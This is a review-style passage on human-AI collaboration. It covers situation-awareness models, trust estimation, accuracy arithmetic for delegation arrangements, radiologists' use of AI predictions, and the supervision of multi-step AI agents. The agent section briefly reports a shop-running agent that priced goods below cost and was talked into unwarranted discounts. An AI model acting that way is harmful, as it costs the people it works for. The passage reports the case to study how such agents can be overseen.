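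To explain a takeover, the model also needs a rule for how missing knowledge causes delay. Suppose an operator who is right about the valve isolates it in 5 seconds and one who is wrong takes 20. The three operators in the table would then average about 7.3, 6.7 and 10.8 seconds. The four-point difference in awareness between the first two changes the average by only about half a second, which a small experiment would probably miss. If an alarm identified the valve, all three might respond equally fast.

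Wickens, McCarley and colleagues developed a much fuller model of this kind, the Attention-Situation Awareness model, for a NASA programme on pilot error. One part uses SEEV to predict where a pilot looks. Another part represents awareness as a number between 0 and 1, which rises when the pilot attends to relevant information and decays otherwise. The model predicts that a pilot whose awareness has decayed is more likely to take a wrong turn while taxiing.

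Becky Hooey and colleagues added a measure of awareness to MIDAS, NASA's simulation of pilots at work. The measure classes each relevant fact as undetected, detected or comprehended, and divides what the simulated pilot knows by what the task requires at that moment. A designer can use this ratio to predict when a proposed cockpit display will leave pilots without information they need. Rehman, Cao and MacGregor (2019) combined ACT-R, the general model of thought behind the drone simulation, with a rule for visual sampling. They used the combined model to predict how more complex surroundings affect drivers' answers to freeze questions.

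Kirlik and Strauss (2006) treated awareness statistically, as the accuracy of a judgement. Their method separates errors caused by an unpredictable situation or an inaccurate display from errors in how the person reads the display and weighs what it shows. It therefore predicts which improvement would help most, since training the operator will do little if the errors come from the display.

All of these models explain how awareness arises, which the term alone does not. However, they mainly predict what people know, while the out-of-the-loop problem concerns what people do when automation stops. The closest test of the latter is the robotic arm study, in which less looking predicted a poorer response to the failure. The study's model could rank the three conditions without representing what the operators knew, so its success is evidence about attention more than awareness.

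### Estimating trust, workload and awareness together

A machine that could tell when its operator had lost track of the situation might be able to help before a takeover. It would need to estimate several states at once, because each calls for different help. An overloaded pilot who is looking at the right things needs less work, while a pilot with time to spare who is looking at the wrong things needs a prompt, even though the two may be performing equally badly. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) likewise considers workload, awareness and trust together when studying handoffs between pilot and machine.

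In *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate all three from what people did. Fifteen participants each completed 12 simulated approaches to a space station. In each, they kept the station centred for 50 seconds, then had 20 seconds to choose between two voltages, aided by an automated recommendation that was right three times out of four.

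The researchers chose one behaviour to indicate each state: how long participants took to confirm the voltage for trust, how quickly they responded to a coloured light for workload, and how many changes in distance and fuel they called out for awareness. After each approach, participants rated all three states on questionnaires, and the researchers fitted statistical models to predict the ratings.

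To test the models, Kintz and colleagues left out each participant in turn and predicted that person's ratings from everyone else's. For trust and awareness, a score of 0 means the model predicts no better than an average rating would, and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

| Information given to the model | Trust | Awareness | Workload ratings predicted to within one point out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
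| The chosen behaviour alone | −0.02 | 0.01 | 56% |
| Also the task and how it was going | 0.18 | 0.51 | 71% |
| Also the person's background | 0.48 | 0.23 | 75% |

The chosen behaviours alone barely predicted a new person's trust or awareness. Adding background information, such as attitudes towards monitoring automation, greatly improved the predictions of trust but worsened those of awareness, perhaps because 15 people are too few to learn how background affects awareness. Models with separate settings for each participant fitted the data best, but predicted left-out ratings less well than their fit suggested. For trust, the most personalised model accounted for 78% of the variation in the data used to fit it but scored only 0.22 on approaches left out of the fitting.

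The model's score of 0.51 for awareness in a new participant is impressive, but the variable selection procedure left out the callouts, the one behaviour meant to indicate awareness. The model relied instead on how hard the task was, how far the participant strayed from the target, how much they moved the joystick and how many approaches they had completed.

The model was also predicting the rating that subtracts demand from understanding. A harder approach can lower that rating without changing what the participant knows, so a model can predict it well from difficulty alone. Kintz and colleagues acknowledge that the rating is confounded with workload, confidence and performance, but they chose it because their trials were too short to freeze. They also recorded eye movements, breathing, heart activity and skin conductance, but analysed these separately. Such signals would not solve the problem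 by themselves, because a model that used them would still be predicting the same confounded rating.

The distinction between prediction and explanation would matter once someone used the model. Suppose engineers add a display that shows pilots their fuel and distance more clearly, but the approach remains just as hard to fly. Pilots might know much more, but a model that estimates awareness from difficulty, tracking and joystick movements would give the same estimate as before. It would also fail to distinguish a pilot who strays off target because she hasn't noticed the drift from one who sees it but can't correct it. Only the first would benefit from being told about the drift.

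## Why the same person and machine do better under some arrangements

Suppose an insurance company has an assessor, Hana, and a program, either of which can judge whether a claim is valid. Hana is right 80% of the time and the program 90%. Valid and invalid claims are equally common, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the program's mistakes are unrelated to Hana's. Out of 1,000 claims, on average, both are right on 720 and both are wrong on 20. They disagree on the other 260, where the program is right 180 times and Hana 80 times.

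The company can keep them both and change only the arrangement. If it delegates every claim to the program, accuracy is 90%. If the program advises and Hana decides, accuracy depends on what she does about the 260 disagreements. Suppose she sides with the program in a share p of them, chosen without regard to who is right. Then

Accuracy = .80 + .10p

This never exceeds 90%. Models of trust and self-confidence mainly predict p, so persuading Hana to trust the program more can raise her accuracy to the program's but no higher.

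To do better than the program, she has to tell its good advice from its bad advice. If she picks the right side of a disagreement with probability q, then

Accuracy = .72 + .26q

which beats full delegation only when q is above about .69. The program wins 69% of the disagreements anyway, so Hana would reach that figure by always siding with it. To exceed it, she has to recognise some of the exceptions, and the strength of her own evidence can help. If she shifts her criterion by the ideal amount, q is .76 and her accuracy is 91.8%. If she shifts it half as far, roughly as people did when sorting the fictional mineral, q is .68 and her accuracy is 89.7%, slightly below the program's.

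The company could also let the program decide and have Hana supervise. If she corrects a share k of its errors and wrongly overrides a share w of its correct decisions, then

Accuracy = .90 + .10k − .90w

Checking helps only if the share of the program's errors that Hana corrects is more than nine times the share of its correct decisions that she spoils, because the program makes nine correct decisions for every error. If she overrides the program whenever she disagrees, she corrects 80% of its errors but spoils 20% of its correct decisions, and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. With the ideal shift, she corrects 32% and spoils 1.6%, a net gain. With half the ideal shift, she corrects 57% and spoils 6.8%, a slight loss.

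To correct an error, Hana has to look at the claim, notice the problem and know enough to fix it, so k depends on attention and awareness as well as judgement. If a heavy workload means that she checks only a random half of the claims, k and w both halve, and accuracy moves closer to 90%, whether it was above or below. Checking too few claims therefore lowers accuracy only if her checks were improving the results, and if they were making the results worse, the company would do better if she stopped checking altogether.

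Finally, the program could handle the claims where its confidence is high and pass the rest to Hana. Suppose its confidence is high on 80% of claims, and it is right about 97.5% of those but only 60% of the rest, which is still 90% overall. Hana is right about 80% of either kind, so accuracy under this split is 94%.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | What mainly determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Hana decides alone | 80% | Her skill |
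| Hana sides with the program in a random half of disagreements | 85% | Trust and self-confidence |
| Hana takes advice, with half the ideal shift | 89.7% | How she weighs evidence |
| The program decides alone | 90% | Its skill |
| The program decides and Hana checks half the claims, with the ideal shift | 90.9% | Attention, awareness and judgement |
| Hana takes advice, with the ideal shift | 91.8% | How she weighs evidence |
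| The program hands over the claims it is unsure about | 94% | How well its confidence tracks its accuracy |

### An average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Matching the better of the two is a demanding standard. Hana, with an accuracy of 89.7%, would fail it even though the program's advice had raised her accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

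According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, combinations are most likely to succeed when people alone outperform the AI alone, and when the task is to create content. Shifting the criterion too little could explain the first finding. If Hana were right 90% of the time and the program 80%, half the ideal shift would make her 92.1% accurate, which is better than either alone. The same habit therefore produces a loss when the machine is better and a gain when the person is better, because the ideal shift is small when the machine is weaker.

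This explanation fits the pattern, but average accuracies can't confirm it because they don't separate how often people sided with the AI from how well they chose when to do so. Only three of the experiments divided the work according to what people and AI each did best, so the average is also weak evidence about handing over selected cases.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

The insurance example assumes that Hana's errors and the program's are unrelated, but the same document could mislead both. Suppose each is as accurate as before, but they are both wrong about the same 60 claims in 1,000 instead of 20. They now disagree about only 180 claims, and the program is right about 140 of those. To improve on the program, Hana has to pick the right answer in more than 78% of the disagreements, and even perfect choices would give an accuracy of 94% instead of 98%.

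*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) centres on overlap of this kind. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an algorithm published in 2019. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm never used. One group of 33 read X-rays of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so the person, the machine and the case stayed the same. The researchers measured accuracy against the average judgement of five chest specialists.

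The algorithm matched the specialists' verdicts better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the algorithm's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the algorithm was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the algorithm was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

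To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a rule for combining evidence:

Log odds with the AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds without the AI)

Perfect reasoners would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI adds to what they already know. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own, so they counted twice what both had seen in the X-ray.

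Double counting can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, which may explain why predictions made some readings worse. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain this by itself, because an estimate that moves in the right direction but stops short is still better than before. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60%, while the AI puts it at 40% from the same image. The AI's figure is lower than hers, so she should probably lower her estimate. But if she treats the prediction as fresh evidence, it counts in favour of the condition, because 40% is well above 10%. With the fitted weights, her estimate rises to 69%.

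Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how double counting would affect them and compared the change in error with the change each model implied. A negative change is an improvement. The average error was 0.22.

| If the radiologist double counts, the AI's evidence seems to point | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Model with double counting | Model without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
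| The right way, no more strongly than it should | 25% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.143 |
| The right way, but too strongly | 52% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| The wrong way | 23% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.060 |

The three observed changes almost cancel when weighted by how common they are, so the average hardly moved. The model with double counting predicts the direction of every change correctly, while the model without it wrongly predicts improvement in the second and third rows. But double counting explains almost none of the harm in the largest group. Agarwal and colleagues also tested the model on the same readings they had fitted it to, and did not preregister the modelling procedure. They have good evidence that radiologists double count, but something else must also be causing harm.

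*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a general theory in which the same mistake plays a central role. In the model, an AI's help can improve or impair people's decisions, depending on how capable the AI is and how much its knowledge overlaps with theirs.

If radiologists use predictions badly, it may be better not to show them any. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide at each level of the algorithm's prediction, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the algorithm should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. Radiologists who combined evidence perfectly should be shown the prediction far more often. The calculation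 uses the measured performance of each arrangement, so it doesn't depend on the fitted rule. But it applies only to this algorithm and to radiologists who use its predictions as these did.

Another option is to let a formula combine the answers, so that nobody has to decide whose to believe. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which pooled answers from people and AI systems were more accurate than those of either alone because the two made different errors. If Hana reported how strongly she leaned towards each answer before seeing the program's, a formula could achieve the 91.8% that she misses by shifting too little. But she might exaggerate her reports to get her way.

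### Who should choose the cases

When a person and a machine divide the cases, someone or something has to choose who gets which. Suppose Hana keeps the half of the claims she feels sure about and delegates the rest to a machine that is right 90% of the time. If she is right about 95% of the claims she keeps, overall accuracy is 92.5%. If her certainty doesn't predict whether she is right, she gets only 80% of them right, and overall accuracy falls to 85%, which is worse than delegating everything.

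In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared people delegating to an AI with an AI delegating to people. They asked 449 people recruited online to label 100 photographs, choosing from ten labels for each. Some could delegate any photograph to an image-recognition AI, knowing its overall accuracy but not its answer. In another condition, the AI delegated a photograph to the person whenever its estimated chance of being right was below people's average accuracy.

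| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72% |
| People could delegate to the AI | 74% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| AI could delegate to people | 87% |

The 87% comes from a simulation. People in that condition labelled all 100 photographs, and the researchers later used their answers for the ones the AI would have handed over. The experiment therefore could not detect whether people who received only difficult photographs would concentrate harder or get discouraged.

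In a second experiment, 453 people also rated their certainty in each answer from 1 to 4. The researchers told one group to delegate whenever their certainty was below 4, and for another group, they delegated those photographs automatically. Automatic delegation increased the share of photographs the AI received from 13% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues blame poor self-knowledge, since people's certainty about difficult photographs was unrelated to how often people got them right.

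Poor self-knowledge may not be the whole explanation. In the group that delegated as they liked, people were right about 87% of the kept photographs they were most certain of, and only 43% of those they were least certain of. If the 87% also applied under automatic delegation, the AI must have been right about only 59% of the photographs it received, far below its usual 77%. The delegated photographs would then have been hard for the AI too. However, Fügener and colleagues suspect that some participants claimed to be certain in order to keep photographs. If so, people were probably right about fewer than 87% of the photographs they kept, and the AI about more than 59% of those it received.

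There is other evidence in the first experiment that the person's and the AI's errors overlapped. On average, at least one of them was right about 89.9% of the photographs, compared with the 93.5% expected if their errors were unrelated.

Fügener and colleagues also conclude that people were not reluctant to use the AI, but their later data make this doubtful. In 2021, they repeated the task with 289 people and gave about half of them feedback after every photograph. Both groups delegated 12% of the photographs and got only 53% to 54% right. They would have got 77% right by delegating every photograph, which took one click each.

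### Forecasting an arrangement before trying it

Giving people the uncertain cases works better the more accurate people are on those cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) predicted how well it would work without modelling anyone's reasoning. Participants saw the AI's estimate, x, of the chance that a statement was true, then judged whether it was true. The researchers measured V(x), how often participants were right at each value of x.

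Suppose an AI gives each statement a calibrated probability x of being true. Deciding alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Suppose also that people are right 85% of the time when x is .95, and 70% of the time when x is .55. The AI should decide the statements where x is .95, because it would be right 95% of the time. People should decide those where x is .55, because the AI would be right only 55% of the time.

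The researchers used V to forecast the accuracy of five arrangements, then tested all five. Every forecast was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the other statements along with the AI's estimate. Hiding the estimate made no detectable difference.

The insurance example gives a similar result. If Hana also saw the program's answers on the claims it handed her, and used them perfectly, accuracy would rise only from 94.0% to 94.1%, because the program's answers carry little information on claims where it is uncertain.

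This is strong evidence that data from one arrangement can predict performance in others. The method assumes that V stays the same when the arrangement changes, which would be false if people tried harder once the easy statements were gone. The assumption seems to have held here. But V does not explain why people do well or badly at a given x, so it cannot predict the effect of training them or redesigning the display.

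In the fact-checking study, people gave the AI too little weight almost entirely because they overrated their own judgement, not because they underrated the AI. In the radiology model, the main fault was giving too little weight to the AI's evidence. Either fault would make a person shift too little toward the AI's answer, but the remedies differ. Fact-checkers may need to see their own mistakes, while radiologists may need more evidence of how accurate the AI is.

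*Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) adds a limit on available human time. In its model, and in data on people classifying images, the AI should do the relatively easy tasks alone, people should do the relatively difficult ones, and the two should work together where they are about equally accurate. Automating the easy tasks also frees people's time for the tasks where they contribute most.

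The best division of work changes as AI improves. The fact-checking experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers used V to calculate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but it would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Similarly, if Hana's program were right 99% of the time, she would have to pick the right side in more than 96% of disagreements to improve on it. An ideal shift would raise accuracy only from 99% to 99.01%.

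### Deciding before or after seeing the answer

When people delegate a photograph to the AI, they commit themselves before they see its answer. They can base the decision on what they know about the AI, the task and themselves, but not on how the AI's answer compares with their own. Waiting for the answer gives them more information, but evaluating it takes time.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) recorded both kinds of decision in quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On some questions, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer without permission, but its team could mute it for the rest of the game. On others, the human players gave an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates, and then chose a final one.

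Muting the AI earned more points for eight of the nine teams. They got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, although they muted at the best moment only 9% of the time. They muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%, by an average of about ten questions. Muting late is partly unavoidable, because a team can't know that an AI is unreliable until it has seen some mistakes.

When players saw the AI's answers first, their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their own answers and 59.4% for those of a randomly chosen AI teammate. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have given 77.6%. Players rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one from an AI (1.7%) or failed to adopt a right answer when their own was wrong (3.9%).

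These results don't establish that people decide better after seeing an answer. The two decisions involved different kinds of question. Muting also affected every remaining question of its kind in the game, while adopting an answer affected only one. A fair comparison would use the same questions for both and, on a random half of them, have players commit before seeing the answer.

The players' mistakes are consistent with double counting. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer, players failed to adopt a right answer 64.5% of the time. Agreement between two sources is good evidence only to the extent that they make different errors. The AI systems' stated confidence was little help, since players who relied on it to revise an answer were right only 52.3% of the time.

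Someone who keeps the final decision may also want a different kind of AI from someone who gives it up. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them advice from three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. One appealed to the person's values and recommended the option those values favoured. Another recommended the same option for other reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

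Participants chose to ask the third adviser 40% of the time, about 8 to 10 percentage points more often than either of the others. This preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about consulting an adviser and 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf.

One explanation is that disagreement is useful to people who still have to decide, because an adviser who always agrees with them can't correct them. If the adviser decides for them, disagreement means they get a choice they don't want. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their tasks were hypothetical. They also inferred each person's preferred option from a questionnaire about values, so some participants may have agreed with a recommendation that was meant to oppose their preference.

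### Supervising work with many steps

Letting a machine act can create new work for its supervisor. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 pilots steered a simulated aircraft, watched its instruments and attacked ground targets. Automation either handled the targets completely or left the pilot to release the weapon. Pilots responded to the instruments faster when they still had to release the weapon, although Hancock had expected them to do better on their other tasks when the automation handled the targets completely.

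The reason may be that pilots knew they would have to report how many targets the fully automatic system had correctly destroyed. Keeping count may have taken more attention than pressing the release. If so, the disadvantage came from how they had to supervise the system, not from full automation itself.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with many steps, give supervisors much more to follow. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), 289 US adults considered tasks such as booking travel and managing money. Many wanted an agent to do much of the work while a person stayed involved or kept the final say. These preferences don't show that the person would catch the agent's mistakes. The paper also cites a study in which 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected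 how much users trusted the agent, how well calibrated that trust was, and how well user and agent performed together.

Several assumptions behind the models in the earlier sections do not hold when people supervise agents. Hana can read a claim and form her own opinion, but someone reviewing a week of an agent's bookkeeping can't do so without repeating much of the work, and may rely on a summary that the agent wrote. If the summary leaves out an error, the reviewer will probably miss it, so the reviewer's judgement is no longer independent evidence.

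The models also mostly treat each output as a separate decision. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with unrelated errors, will complete a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time. Reviewing every step of this agent's work would reduce errors only if the share of errors the reviewer corrected were more than 99 times the share of correct steps she spoiled. If she corrected 80% of the errors but wrongly changed 1% of the correct steps, she would add more errors than she removed. Asking the agent to recheck a step would be safer than changing it, because a false alarm would then only waste time.

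The timing of reviews also matters. Suppose an agent makes an error once every 200 minutes on average, every minute of work after the error has to be redone, and a review takes five minutes. Under the formula for an ideal monitor, the best interval between reviews is then about 45 minutes. But the formula assumes that harm builds up gradually and that the reviewer can undo it. Wheeler and colleagues mention an agent that ran a small shop for a month, priced goods below cost and let people talk it into unwarranted discounts. A reviewer can later correct a price, but can't easily take back a discount from a customer who has left. For such actions, the agent has to ask for approval first, and the approver has to judge the action without seeing its result.

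It is also harder for users to learn how reliable an agent is. In the experiments on reliability, people usually found out after each trial whether the machine had been right. With an agent, users may discover a mistake weeks later or never, and the next task may be quite different from the last. A user who has watched an agent book ten flights correctly has learned little about whether it can negotiate a lease, but may expect it to do well anyway.

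Researchers could measure how much these problems matter by planting known errors in an agent's plan and in its later steps. Some participants would approve only the plan, some each step, and some the finished work. Researchers would record how long participants take, the share of errors they correct, and the share of correct steps they spoil. The two shares would show whether an arrangement fails because people miss errors or because they interfere with good work.
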